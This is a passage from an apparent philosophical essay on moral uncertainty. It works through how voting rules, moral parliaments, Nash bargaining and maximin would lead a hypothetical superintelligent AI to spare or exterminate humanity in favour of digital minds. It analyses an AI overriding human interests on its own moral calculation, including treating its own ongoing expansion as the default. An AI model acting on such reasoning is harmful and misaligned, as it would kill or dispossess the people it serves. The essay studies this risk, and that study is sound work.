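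| Total welfare view | 40% | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| The other three | 60% | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Total, weighted by credence | | 0.8 | −1.2 | 0.4 |

Replace, the gentle replacement, wins, and humanity dies because the AI considered a crueler plan that no theory ranks first. The total welfare view ranks that plan between Replace and Refrain, which doubles the difference between their scores. The other theories rank it below both, which leaves the difference unchanged.

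More plans of this kind make things worse. Say there are M ways of replacing humans and N ways of leaving them alone, and every theory agrees about the order within each group. The total welfare view puts all the first group above the second, and the other theories do the opposite. If p is the AI's credence in the total welfare view, the best way of replacing humans beats the best way of leaving them alone whenever

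p × M > (1 − p) × N

With 99 ways of replacing humans and one way of leaving them alone, any credence above 1 percent in a theory that favors replacement is enough for replacement to win. Swamping returns, but it now depends on the number of options instead of the size of the stakes. Extra options could also protect humans, such as leaving them alone but pointlessly burning down one forest, or two. However, a superintelligence probably has far more ways to rearrange the universe than to leave it as it is.

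Even Reserve can lose to Replace if the AI adds options. Suppose it adds two crueler versions of Replace to the original four, and each scores less than a thousandth of a point below Replace on the total welfare view. That view ranks both above Reserve. If the other theories rank them last, Replace beats Reserve by 1.9 to 1.6.

Range normalization can make the same mistake in the three-option case, but only if, on the other theories, the crueler plan is more than one and a half times as far below Refrain as gentle replacement is. The Borda rule makes the mistake even if the crueler plan adds only one stubbed toe.

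MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that dropping a losing option can change the winner. In one of their cases, a manager chooses among three job applicants and the Borda rule picks the third. If the first withdraws, it picks the second. They consider this a reasonable objection but aren't persuaded by it. They think the main reasons for wanting consistency are that inconsistent agents might make a series of bad trades and that voters could exploit the rule by lying, and that neither is compelling here. But the crueler plan is a problem even though nobody trades or lies, because including it settles whether humans should live when it has no bearing on that question.

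### Does it help to give options sizes?

Like variance normalization, the Borda rule is sensitive to how finely the agent divides its options. MacAskill and colleagues describe Sophie, who can stop a runaway train from killing five people by flipping a switch, which would kill one person, or by pushing a large man onto the track. Given her credences, the Borda rule recommends flipping the switch. If she can flip it left or right, with the same result, and these count as two options, the rule recommends doing nothing.

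Their remedy is again to give each option a size, or measure, with the sizes adding up to one. An option's score is then the total size of the options ranked below it minus the total size of those ranked above it. If flipping the switch has a size of one third and is split into flipping it left and flipping it right, each gets one sixth. Sophie's scores don't change, and she flips the switch.

This works for exact duplicates, but the crueler plan isn't a duplicate, because every theory ranks it below the gentle one. Let c be its size. With 40 percent credence in the total welfare view, gentle replacement scores c minus 0.2 times the size of Refrain. Refrain scores 0.2 times the combined size of the other two options. Since the sizes add up to one, Refrain wins only if

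c < 0.2

Suppose Replace and Refrain each had a size of one half before the AI noticed the crueler plan, and the AI now splits Replace's half equally between the two versions. The crueler plan's size is then one quarter, which is over the limit. Gentle replacement scores 0.15 and Refrain 0.10, so everyone still dies. The limit falls as credence in the total welfare view rises. At 45 percent credence, the crueler plan's size would have to be below 0.1 for Refrain to win.

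The remedy works better with the original four options. If each starts with a quarter of the total size and the AI divides Replace's quarter equally among the gentle version and two crueler ones, Reserve wins again. The remedy would also work if the AI gave half the total size to replacing humans and half to leaving them alone, then divided both halves just as finely. The vote would then be close to 60 to 40 for leaving them alone.

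But a measure based on how many arrangements of matter count as each option would probably give nearly everything to the arrangements without humans.

Other voting rules handle the crueler plan better. Refrain still beats both kinds of replacement by 60 to 40, so every Condorcet method chooses it. One such method, Black's rule, chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one and uses the Borda rule otherwise. *A characterization of Black's voting rule* (Barberà and Bossert, 2025) traces it to a 1958 book by Duncan Black. In *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice* (2018), the economist Klaus Nehring criticizes the Borda rule for being "highly and implausibly sensitive" to near-duplicates and to options that everyone thinks are worse than another. He proposes weighting each comparison with an option by how many voters rank that option first. No theory ranks the crueler plan first, so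 comparisons with it would carry no weight.

Both repairs have a drawback. Black's rule is a Condorcet method, so it can respond to new evidence the wrong way, as Jane did. Nehring's rule isn't an ordinary scoring rule, because its weights change with the AI's credences. MacAskill and colleagues' argument that scoring rules respond properly therefore doesn't apply to it.

### Arrow's theorem

No voting rule can avoid all these problems. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings into a single ranking can meet all of the following conditions. The rule must work for any set of rankings and always produce a consistent order. If every voter prefers one option to another, the result must rank the preferred option higher. No voter may be a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail. The order of two options in the result may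 depend only on how each voter orders those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The voting rules a morally uncertain AI could use violate different conditions. For fixed credences, My Favorite Theory makes the theory with the highest credence a dictator, meaning that its ranking always becomes the AI's ranking. Pairwise majority voting has no dictator, and its comparison of two plans doesn't depend on which other plans are available, but it can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The Borda rule always produces an order, but adding a crueler plan to the options can reverse its ranking of the existing ones.

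Arrow's theorem applies only to rules that use nothing but rankings. It doesn't cover expected choiceworthiness, which also uses how much better each theory considers one option than another, and compares those differences across theories. If the scale for comparing theories is fixed, adding an option never changes the order of the others. An AI that has only rankings will therefore have to violate at least one of Arrow's conditions, but the theorem doesn't show that hedging between theories is hopeless.

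Perhaps the independence condition is too strict. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, discusses a weaker version from the economist Eric Maskin, under which the result between two candidates may also depend on how many others each voter ranks between them. That number is some evidence of how strongly the voter prefers one to the other. The Borda rule satisfies this weaker condition.

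This isn't a very convincing defense of how the AI treats the crueler plan. The total welfare view does put a large gap between Replace and Refrain, but the crueler plan is no evidence that this gap is larger than the one on the rights view. The plan ranks between them on the total welfare view and below both on the rights view simply because it is another way of replacing humans.

### Tarsney's objections

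Christian Tarsney thinks the voting approach misrepresents theories that only rank options. In *Rationality and Moral Risk* (2017), he points out that counting ranks makes sense in an election because voters have preferences of different strengths, and the number of candidates a voter ranks between two others gives a rough estimate of how much more the voter prefers one to the other. If a moral theory has no strengths to estimate, there is no reason moving up two places should count exactly twice as much as moving up one. He thinks rescaling the scores to equal variance makes this worse, because a bare ranking has no variance.

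MacAskill and colleagues reply that Borda scores are only a way of reaching a decision and don't represent choiceworthiness on these theories. Tarsney later concedes part of the point in *Vive la Différence?*, saying that the charge of arbitrariness is hard to sustain because treating every step in a ranking alike is the most natural choice. The Borda rule also has some attractive properties, such as never selecting an option that loses every pairwise vote.

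Tarsney puts more weight on irrelevant alternatives. He imagines an agent with a million options and ten theories, all of which agree that only a hundred of the options are good. Nine theories rank all the bad options in detail, but the tenth ranks them equal, so its scores vary much less and equalizing the variances stretches them. Tarsney says this guarantees that the tenth theory's favorite wins, even if the agent has only 1 percent credence in that theory, but this slightly overstates the effect. A step in the tenth theory's ranking of the good options counts about 58 times as much as a step in the others', so at 1 percent credence it has a little over half the combined weight of the other nine. Those nine could outvote it if they agreed, but if they disagreed, its favorite would usually win.

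This flaw could save humanity. Suppose the AI has 10,000 options and only one spares us. A rights view that forbids all the others equally puts that option 100 standard deviations above them. A theory that ranks all 10,000 without ties has only about 3.5 standard deviations between its best and worst options. If every other theory ranked the options without ties or gaps, a 4 percent credence in the rights view would be enough to protect us. But if the rights view also ranked the forbidden options by how cruel they were, most of this protection would disappear, even though the view would forbid killing us just as strictly.

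Tarsney accepts that irrelevant alternatives are much less of a problem for a broad Borda rule, which ranks every conceivable option. A crueler plan would already be in the ranking, so noticing it would change nothing. But a broad Borda rule is as hard to use as broad normalization, and it might not help humans anyway. The total welfare view presumably ranks a vast number of conceivable futures between Refrain and Replace, and each would increase Replace's lead over Refrain in that view's scores.

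Tarsney argues that a measure doesn't solve the problem either, because it is extremely difficult to define one in a principled way without absurd practical results. He has suggested returning to a Condorcet method. One version discards an option if another beats it and does at least as well against every other option. With the crueler plan available, this version would leave only Refrain.

Tarsney's last objection is that moral theories differ in too many ways for one conversion to handle. Some only divide acts into permitted and forbidden. Others have several dimensions of value, infinite values, or options that can't be compared. He tentatively prefers a staged procedure, in which the agent first combines the theories that have enough in common, using whatever rule suits them, and then combines the results using a rule that needs less information.

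MacAskill and colleagues considered a procedure like this and rejected it. In their example, an agent has 4/9 credence in a theory that only ranks the options, in the order A, B, C. The rest is split between two theories whose scores can be compared with each other. One, with 2/9, scores A, B and C at 20, 10 and 0, and the other, with 3/9, scores them at 0, 10 and 20. The first stage merges these two into a single ranking that puts C first, with a combined weight of 5/9, so C wins. If the agent then loses all credence in the theory that had 2/9, the ranking-only theory has 4/7 of the weight and the other has 3/7, so A wins even though the agent has given up a theory that favors A.

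Tarsney replied that averaging everything at once can have the same fault if the agent is also unsure about facts. Suppose the AI thinks digital minds are only very slightly more likely to be happy than miserable. On the total welfare view, Replace then has only a small expected advantage, but equalizing the variances could make that advantage as large as if the AI were certain they would be happy. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively propose averaging over facts and moral theories together, instead of first working out each theory's expected scores. They admit that this overrides any moral theory with its own view about how to handle risk.

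The staged procedure could be especially dangerous for humans. Suppose the rights view only ranks options, while the other three theories share a unit of well-being. If the AI combines those three first, the enormous stakes under the total welfare view could determine the group's ranking, with Replace at the top. The group would then outvote the rights view by 70 percent of the AI's credence to 30, and the AI would kill everyone. The group's 70 percent would include 30 percent from the person-affecting and suffering-focused views, even though both rank Replace last or equal last.

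## What would a bargain among moral theories give humanity?

A vote adds up the theories' rankings without allowing trades between them, even though an obvious trade is available among the AI's theories. Keeping a region for humans would reduce total welfare very little, while killing everyone would be a catastrophe on the rights view. Delegates representing these theories would soon notice the possible trade if they could talk before voting.

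Nick Bostrom suggested such a procedure, the moral parliament, in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote, and the agent does what they decide. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, which reposts Bostrom's summary, calls the method under-specified. Newberry and Ord later filled in some of the rules.

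Newberry and Ord wanted to avoid a tyranny of the majority. If the option with the most votes always wins, delegates with more than half the seats have no reason to negotiate. Under proportional chances voting, an option with 30 percent of the votes has a 30 percent chance of winning, so even a large majority has a reason to offer a small minority a compromise. But a real lottery could select an option that nearly everyone opposes. Newberry and Ord therefore have the delegates negotiate and vote as if a lottery would decide, and then pick the option with the most votes. Real politicians would see through this, but because the parliament is imaginary, we can stipulate that its delegates don't know.

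Suppose the AI's parliament has 100 delegates. Without a deal, 40 vote for Replace, 30 for Refrain, 20 for Reserve and 10 for End life, so they expect a lottery with a 50 percent chance that everyone dies. By the scores in the example, that lottery is worth about 0.60 to the total welfare delegates and 0.48 to the rights delegates. If both groups switch to Reserve, it gets 90 votes, which raises the lottery's value to about 0.90 for the total welfare delegates and 0.81 for the rights delegates. Both groups therefore switch, so Reserve wins and humans survive.

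The total welfare delegates would accept this deal even if they held nearly every seat. In a parliament with only total welfare and rights delegates, they gain from the switch as long as the rights delegates hold more than about one seat in a thousand.

However, the deal works because of what the rights delegates would do without it. Suppose the minority consists of 20 person-affecting delegates instead. They vote for Reserve, their favorite, with or without a deal. Voting for Replace gives the 80 total welfare delegates a 20 percent chance of losing a thousandth of a point, while switching to Reserve would make that loss certain, so they vote for Replace and win. The person-affecting delegates could threaten to vote for Refrain, which they like less than Reserve but which would cost the other side nearly everything. If they won't bluff, they have nothing to bargain with, because their favorite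 option would cost the other side so little.

### The Nash solution

The parliament doesn't settle which deal the delegates reach when several would suit everyone. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, drop the voting and use a formula from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining. It starts from a disagreement point, the outcome that counts as what happens if the theories reach no deal. Let p₁ be the agent's credence in the first theory, u₁(A) that theory's score for option A, and d₁ its score for the disagreement point. The agent picks the option, or the lottery over options, that maximizes

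(u₁(A) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(A) − d₂)^p₂ × …

and considers only options that no theory ranks below the disagreement point. Each bracket is one theory's gain from the deal. Since the gains are multiplied, an option that gives one theory almost nothing does badly even if the others gain a lot.

Multiplying all of one theory's scores by a million changes the product for every option by the same factor, so it can't change the choice. The AI therefore needs no exchange rate between theories, and the total welfare view can't outweigh the others by using a larger unit. How finely the AI divides its theories doesn't matter either. If it splits the total welfare view into two copies with 25 and 15 percent, their exponents still add up to 0.4.

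The formula is less reassuring when no compromise is available. Suppose the AI can choose only Replace or Refrain, and the disagreement point is the worst available score on each theory. (The worst scores may come from different options, so this point needn't be something that could happen.) If r is the probability of Replace, the total welfare view's gain is proportional to r, and the gain on each of the other three is proportional to 1 − r. The AI maximizes

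r^0.4 × (1 − r)^0.6

which is highest at r = 0.4. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove the general result for two theories that disagree about two options: with this disagreement point, the solution is a lottery weighted by credence. For humanity, that means a 40 percent chance of extinction.

They count a related feature against the approach. A donor torn between poverty and animal welfare may want to split her money. The Nash solution can recommend this, but it ranks a weighted coin flip that sends the whole sum to one cause just as highly, and they doubt that people who like splitting would see the two as equally good. The objection is much more serious when the coin flip determines whether everyone dies.

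With all four options available, the AI never has to take that gamble. The worst score on every theory is 0, so the gains equal the scores in the table. The best lottery is about 80 percent Reserve and 20 percent Refrain, and humans survive either way. The lottery includes Refrain because Reserve alone would score only 0.001 on the suffering-focused view, which would greatly reduce the product of the gains. If the AI had to choose one option for certain, it would choose Reserve.

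How much credence does it take to get humans a reserve? Suppose the AI has only two theories, the total welfare view and a rival, in which it has credence q. Replace is the worst outcome on the rival theory. Compared with Replace, a reserve costs the total welfare view a fraction e of everything it could gain over the disagreement point. If the AI chooses Reserve with probability s and Replace otherwise, the total welfare view's gain is 1 − es and the rival's is proportional to s. So the AI maximizes

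(1 − es)^(1 − q) × s^q

Setting the derivative to zero gives s = q/e. A probability can't exceed one, so the AI keeps the reserve for certain whenever q is at least e. If q is smaller, it keeps the reserve with probability q/e.

A rival theory therefore needs a credence of only 0.1 percent to secure a reserve that gives up a thousandth of the attainable value. For Bostrom's Milky Way reserve, a credence of one in a hundred billion would be enough. The rival theory must rank Reserve above Replace, but how highly it scores Reserve doesn't matter. If Refrain is also available and the rival theory prefers it, the AI may give Refrain some probability too, but humans also survive under Refrain.

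This is a special case of a condition that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use to determine when bargaining becomes fanatical. Letting a credence of one in a hundred billion determine whether everyone lives does look fanatical. But under this rule, a theory with so little credence prevails only where the other side loses almost nothing, which is much easier to accept than letting a tiny credence determine the fate of the whole universe.

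### What happens without a deal?

In a real negotiation, circumstances usually determine the disagreement point, which is what happens if the talks fail. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that bargaining among moral theories is only a metaphor, so somebody has to choose the disagreement point. They suggest several, including each theory's worst outcome, a lottery that picks each theory's favorite option with probability equal to the credence in that theory (random dictator), and doing nothing. The table adds a case in which the AI is already converting matter when it starts to bargain. The credences and scores are the same in every case.

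| If there is no deal | The bargain | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Each theory gets its worst score | 80% Reserve, 20% Refrain | 0% |
| Random dictator | 62% Reserve, 8% Refrain, 30% End life | 30% |
| The AI does nothing | Refrain | 0% |
| The AI goes on converting matter | Replace | 100% |

The random dictator result is surprising, since End life is the favorite of a theory with only 10 percent credence. Without a deal, the expected score is 0.60 on the total welfare view and 0.37 on the suffering-focused view. The bargain must at least match both scores, but the two views disagree about nearly everything, and no mixture of Reserve and Refrain is good enough on both. End life scores a little higher than Refrain on the suffering-focused view and almost as high on the total welfare view, so including it helps to close the gap. It scores much worse on the other two theories,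 but the bargain is still acceptable on both because the lottery without a deal has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone.

If the AI does nothing when the theories fail to agree, the rights view gets its best possible score without a deal, and any option except Refrain would leave it worse off. It can therefore veto every other option, even if the AI's credence in it is one in a million. This is good for humans here, but a theory that forbids interfering with nature could likewise stop the AI from curing a disease, even if the AI had only the slightest credence in that theory.

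When the AI is already converting matter, the total welfare view scores 1 without a deal. No agreement could raise that score, and sparing even one planet would lower it, so this view holds the veto. The AI carries on and everyone dies, however little credence the AI has in the total welfare view. The small fraction e no longer protects humanity, because that protection relied on the total welfare view scoring lower without a deal than with one.

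The total welfare view could have something to lose if the conversion might fail. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that humans or a rival AI would stop it and leave the universe empty, and that a deal would remove this risk. The view's score without a deal is then 0.99, so it gains by conceding a thousandth. If nobody can stop the AI, the view has no such reason to make a deal. An engineer who wanted to use this rule would need to set the disagreement point before the AI acted, and make sure that the AI didn't later treat its own expansion as the default.

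Even the worst-outcome version is open to a kind of manipulation. Suppose the AI, choosing between Replace and Refrain, also considers the painful way of replacing humanity that distorted the Borda rule's result. This crueler plan lowers the worst score given by the theories that oppose replacement, so their delegates would lose more if bargaining broke down, and they settle for less. If those theories rank the crueler plan half as far below Replace as they rank Replace below Refrain, the chance of extinction rises from 40 percent to 60.

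Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose a remedy for this. In their example, a grant-maker receives four applications, one of which proposes to inject rats with random chemicals and is worse than another application on both of his theories. They think he should choose among the other three as if the rat proposal had never arrived. He will do so if, when finding each theory's worst score, he leaves out any option that is worse than some alternative on at least one theory and no better on the rest. This rule excludes the crueler plan, which is worse than gentle replacement on all four theories, so the chance of extinction goes back to 40 percent.

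### Larger and smaller shares

The AI might be much more confident in the total welfare view than the example assumes. If the only options are Replace and Refrain, the chance of extinction equals the AI's credence in that view, so at 70 percent credence there is a 70 percent chance that everyone dies. With all four options and each theory's worst score as the disagreement point, raising that credence to 70 percent makes Reserve more likely. If the other theories keep their relative proportions, the bargain becomes about 93 percent Reserve and 7 percent Refrain.

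At 99 percent, the AI would almost certainly keep a reserve, but there would also be a chance of about one in 1,500 that it ended all life. This is because the rights and person-affecting views would have so little weight that the bargain would compensate the suffering-focused view with a small probability of the option it ranks highest. So a small share is enough to save humans from a theory that counts a reserve as a very small loss, but it gives much less protection from one that counts it as a large loss.

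### Credence as property

In the Nash formula, a theory's credence is its bargaining power, but credence could instead be treated as wealth. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, begin with the example of Jane, who is giving away her fortune and is torn between a theory that favors deworming pills for distant children and one that favors local soup kitchens. They think she should divide the money in proportion to her credences, whereas maximizing expected choiceworthiness would usually send all of it to one cause. They note that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy already divides its money among worldviews in a roughly similar way.

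They therefore treat each theory as the owner of a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in that theory. The owners can spend their shares as they like or make contracts. Plant (2022) had proposed an informal version of this in *Wheeling and dealing*.

Contracts matter when the owners would otherwise waste their money. In one example, Jane divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism, which favors a fertility charity, and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people, which favors a contraception charity. On each theory, a dollar is worth 10 if it goes to the favored charity, −10 if it goes to the opposing one, and 3 if it goes to malaria nets. If each owner funds its favorite, the effects cancel out and the money achieves nothing on either theory. Giving it all to malaria nets achieves 3 per dollar on both. The Nash solution, with the split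 as the disagreement point, sends everything to malaria nets.

Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* gives a further reason to prefer ownership, which is that bargaining can leave a theory with less because it is averse to risk. Suppose a donor has 60 percent credence in a theory that favors global health and 40 percent in one that favors fighting climate change. Suppose also that the health theory is risk-averse enough to rank a guaranteed 36 percent of the money as highly as a 60 percent chance of all of it. With random dictator as the disagreement point, the Nash solution then gives health only about half the money. Theories that protect humans could easily be in this position. If a theory gives weight mainly to existing people, losing Earth is a disaster and gaining another galaxy adds little, so its delegates would accept a small but certain share.

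If the AI used Lloyd's approach, a representative of the total welfare view would own 40 percent of the accessible universe, and representatives of the rights view, the person-affecting view and the suffering-focused view would own 30, 20 and 10 percent. If Earth went to the total welfare representative, trade would probably still save humanity, because on that view our planet is worth no more than the same amount of matter elsewhere. The rights representative could offer two planets for it, and both would be better off.

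Almost any share of the universe would be enough to spare humanity. If there are a hundred billion galaxies with a hundred billion stars each, a theory with a credence of one in ten billion trillion would get one star and its planets. But the theories must be able to trade their shares before any of them acts, and all must agree that owning a planet includes owning the people on it. Some theories of rights would deny that anyone could own Earth in this sense, or that its inhabitants' lives should be traded.

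Some choices can't be divided, either. Kaczmarek and colleagues use a trolley case in which an agent has 10 percent credence in a theory that favors pushing a man in front of the trolley. The agent must either push him or not. They consider giving each theory a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the agent's credence in that theory. The ticket owners can make contracts before the draw, and if they don't, the agent pushes the man with a probability of 10 percent. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Their alternative is to let the owners bargain as if there would be a draw, then take the option most likely to win it. If Replace and Refrain were the only options, the AI would spare humanity, because Refrain would have a 60 percent chance of winning and Replace 40 percent. But the AI would choose Replace once its credence in the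 total welfare view passed 50 percent.

Lloyd also wants a rule that works for theories without the numerical structure that Nash's formula requires. In his version, each owner first accepts only its favorite outcome, then gradually accepts lower-ranked ones until all the owners accept the same one. If the AI's four options all count as better than no deal, and the AI can't use lotteries, Reserve and Refrain tie. Credence makes no difference at this stage because it affects only what each owner would have without a deal.

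### Humans nearby, everything else far away

Shulman and Bostrom's split, which gives humans 0.01 percent of resources and digital minds the rest, looks like the result of a negotiation. Humans would get ten million of the hundred billion galaxies. One reason Shulman and Bostrom give for preferring this split to giving either side everything is "realpolitik".

The Nash formula supports their conclusion over a wide range of credences. Suppose, in line with their estimates, that the split scores 0.9999 on the total welfare view and 0.9 from an ordinary human perspective, while each extreme scores 1 for one side and 0 for the other. With the worst outcomes as the disagreement point, an agent that divides its credence between these two perspectives chooses the split for certain if its credence in the human one is between 0.01 percent and 90 percent. If each theory instead owned a share of the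 universe equal to the agent's credence in it, an agent with 30 percent credence in the human perspective would start by giving humans 30 percent of the universe.

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a guest essay for the research organization Forethought, proposes something close to this split. It argues that humans should eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reason carefully about ethics, because such AIs could be more virtuous than people, make better decisions and act faster. It adds that humans should hand over this power only after they have good evidence that the AIs are aligned, are able philosophers, and are willing to change their values for good reasons.

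The essay proposes that these AIs find and follow objective moral truths, if there are any. If there are none, they should act as if a parliament of theories had decided, with seats in proportion to the views that people would reach after ideal reflection. In its example, totalists hold 50 percent of the seats, supporters of a person-affecting view hold 30 percent, and supporters of critical-level theories hold 20 percent. In Bostrom and Ord's parliament, by contrast, the seats represent the agent's own credence in each theory.

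Whether that parliament would keep humans alive depends on its procedure. Suppose critical-level theories score the example's options much as the total welfare view does, since the digital minds would be very happy. Delegates with 70 percent of the seats then favor Replace. Person-affecting delegates hold the other 30 percent, and nobody represents a right not to be killed. If everyone gets their worst outcome when bargaining fails, the Nash solution is Reserve. Under Newberry and Ord's procedure, the person-affecting delegates are again too moderate to threaten anyone, and Replace wins by 70 to 30 unless they bluff.

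The essay also proposes protecting humans by leaving them complete control of the solar system and a large share of resources, while AIs decide what to do with the rest of the universe. It argues that commonsense morality mostly concerns what happens near Earth, and that distant galaxies take so long to reach that people who care little about the far future would hardly miss them. If the best use of space is to fill it with happy people, both sides get most of what they want.

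But Bentham's Bulldog also wants people to follow the moral truth wherever it conflicts with their values. If the AIs concluded that total utilitarianism was true, they would have no moral reason to leave us the solar system unless doing so served some further purpose. They would have to honor the deal as a binding promise or law, even when they could do more good by breaking it.

Shulman and Bostrom think it is easy to describe a future in which humans and digital minds both do well, but much harder to stop one side from later overriding the other's interests. They suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement and who pass that commitment on to the minds they design. They compare the moral case for human privileges to the case for protecting minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family.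 They are unsure whether it is acceptable to engineer minds to consent.

### One decision or many?

Newberry and Ord's main objection to their own approach is that its choices can run in a circle, as Ursula's trades did. An agent that makes decisions one at a time can make a series of choices that is worse on every theory than another available series. Its delegates would do better to trade away choices that hardly matter to them for ones that do, but they can't if each session covers only one choice.

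Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the Nash solution has a similar fault, which they call the problem of small worlds. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and she must give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism, on which the donation matters much more, and a commonsense theory, on which the killing does. The four combinations have these scores:

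| | Total utilitarianism | Commonsense theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny treats this as one decision, she lets the two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, following each theory on the issue to which it gives the most weight. If she treats it as two decisions, she flips a coin for each and has a one in four chance of the combination that scores −9 under both theories.

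Humanity's survival could likewise depend on whether the AI decides our galaxy's fate separately. Häggström argued that the choice about Bostrom's reserve affects only the Milky Way, so the bliss in other galaxies is irrelevant. If the AI adopts that framing and settles the fate of every other galaxy before applying the bargain to ours, converting the Milky Way becomes the best outcome on the total welfare view and preserving it the worst. Keeping the reserve then sacrifices everything at stake on that view, rather than a hundred-billionth of it, and the Nash solution is once again a lottery with a 40 percent chance that we die.

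An agent could avoid this by deciding everything at once, but Newberry and Ord think that would be hopelessly complicated for a person, so they suggest using common sense about which choices to bundle. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a more definite rule, which says that an agent's options are the plans it is able to decide on now. Jenny can easily settle both of her questions together, though no human can settle a plan for the rest of a lifetime. A superintelligence could presumably decide on a plan for the whole accessible universe, so under this rule it ought to bundle our galaxy with all the others, which is the version in which humans do well.

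The AI might still reconsider the bargain later. Lloyd lets theories make contracts about future choices, but he doesn't think an agent should be bound by credences it has given up. At any time, the agent should do what its theories would have agreed to if it had always had its present credences and evidence. If the AI kept a reserve for a thousand years and then became certain of the total welfare view, the theories that had bargained for the reserve would own nothing, and the AI would be free to convert it. This is sensible for an honest inquirer, who shouldn't keep giving resources to a view they now think is false, but it means the people living in the reserve would be safe only as long as the AI doubted the total welfare view.

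### Theories that care what happens everywhere

Giving humans the nearby stars and the AI the rest works for theories that can be satisfied within one region of space. The suffering-focused view can't be, so Reserve scores only 0.001 on it. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that the deal has such limits. Most people would object to giant torture chambers anywhere in space, and many would be horrified if the best use of the universe turned out to be an enormous population of lives barely worth living.

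The best reply is to look for a better compromise. Newberry and Ord let delegates propose new options, and Shulman and Bostrom argue that measures against the mass production of misery belong in any consensus, because total utilitarians also want to avoid it. Suppose the AI could build its digital minds in a way that made them far less likely to suffer but also somewhat less happy. Suppose also that this option, Careful Reserve, scores 0.95 on the total welfare view, 0.9 on the rights view, 1 on the person-affecting view and 0.5 on the suffering-focused view. The Nash solution then picks Careful Reserve for certain, whether the disagreement point is each theory's worst score or random dictator, which removes the 30 percent chance that the AI ends all life.

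These scores are invented, and such a universe might still score almost nothing on a stricter suffering-focused view. But the example shows why being good at thinking up options helps an agent that uses bargaining, whereas extra options could distort the result of the Borda rule.

Supporters of the total welfare view may object to the whole approach because it takes no account of how much more is at stake on their theory. Lloyd accepts that his rule would recommend the same acts if an agent moved all its credence in a theory to a version of it on which everything matters a hundred times as much. He defends this by denying that the stakes of different theories can ever be compared. Someone who thinks such comparisons are sometimes possible will conclude that the rule ignores relevant evidence.

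Greaves and Cotton-Barratt did not recommend the bargaining approach they had developed. In their 2019 draft, they tentatively judge it inferior to at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness that normalizes each theory's scores, because of the bargaining approach's lotteries and the problem of small worlds. They thought its resistance to fanaticism was the best reason to disagree with this judgment. Their conclusion is milder in the published version, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, where they write of the bargaining approach that "neither is it clearly inferior".

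Neither averaging normalized scores nor Nash bargaining is always safer for humans. When the AI must choose between Replace and Refrain and averages the scores, it spares everyone at 40 percent credence in the total welfare view and no one at 70 percent. If it uses the Nash solution, with each theory's worst score as the disagreement point, it chooses between the two options by lottery in both cases.

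## Does caution about moral error favor human survival?

An AI that might be about to commit the worst crime in history has reason to be careful, and it could be careful in three ways. Caution about outcomes is a dislike of gambling on what will happen. An AI with no moral doubts might still prefer a guaranteed good future to a coin flip between a wonderful future and an empty one. Caution about theories is a dislike of the risk of acting on a false moral theory, and an AI can have it even when it knows exactly what every option would bring about. Caution about irreversible acts is a preference for acts that the AI could later undo. None of the three reliably keeps humans alive.

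The AI in the example knows the result of each option, so only caution about theories can affect its choice there.

### Judging each option by its worst score

The most cautious rule, maximin, picks the option with the highest worst score. Dietrich and Jabarian (2021), in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, define an option's value under this rule as the lowest score it gets from any theory with positive credence. Refrain's lowest score is 0.01, from the total welfare view. Reserve's is 0.001, from the suffering-focused view. Replace and End life each score 0 on at least one theory. The AI therefore picks Refrain and leaves everything alone.

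Humans survive, but the choice between Refrain and Reserve depends on a difference of less than a hundredth of a point. Reserve would win if Refrain scored 0.0009 on the total welfare view, which would still be generous for one inhabited planet among a hundred billion galaxies. Reserve would also win if the AI gave up the suffering-focused view, because Reserve's lowest score would then be 0.9. The AI gives that view only 10 percent credence, but the view would have the same effect at one in a million, since maximin ignores how likely a theory is.

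Maximin gives no guidance when no compromise is available. If the AI can choose only Replace or Refrain, and it rescales each theory's scores to those two options, each option is the worst according to some theory. Both then have a minimum score of 0, so maximin does not favor sparing humanity over replacing it.

The rule also requires more information than expected choiceworthiness does. Adding 5 to every score in the suffering-focused view leaves that theory unchanged and raises every option's expected score by the same amount. Under maximin, the same change makes Reserve win by 0.9 to 0.01, because Reserve's worst score no longer comes from the suffering-focused view. An AI that uses maximin must therefore know how the levels of different theories compare, as well as the sizes of their gaps.

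Dietrich and Jabarian point out that philosophers have had a similar argument about justice. John Rawls and John Harsanyi each imagined someone choosing a society without knowing which of its members they would be. Rawls thought this person should use maximin, while Harsanyi thought they should maximize expected utility. The comparison gives maximin little support here, because someone at the bottom of society suffers for it, while a false moral theory can't be harmed when the AI ignores it.

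### Giving more weight to the worse cases

Buchak's rule, which Baker considered as a remedy for swamping, is less extreme. She developed this rule, called risk-weighted expected utility, for uncertainty about facts, but an AI could apply it to moral theories. It lists an option's scores from worst to best, x₁, x₂ and so on. Let P₂ be the probability of getting at least x₂, and P₃ the probability of getting at least x₃. In the form that Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, gives, the option's value is

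x₁ + r(P₂) × (x₂ − x₁) + r(P₃) × (x₃ − x₂) + …

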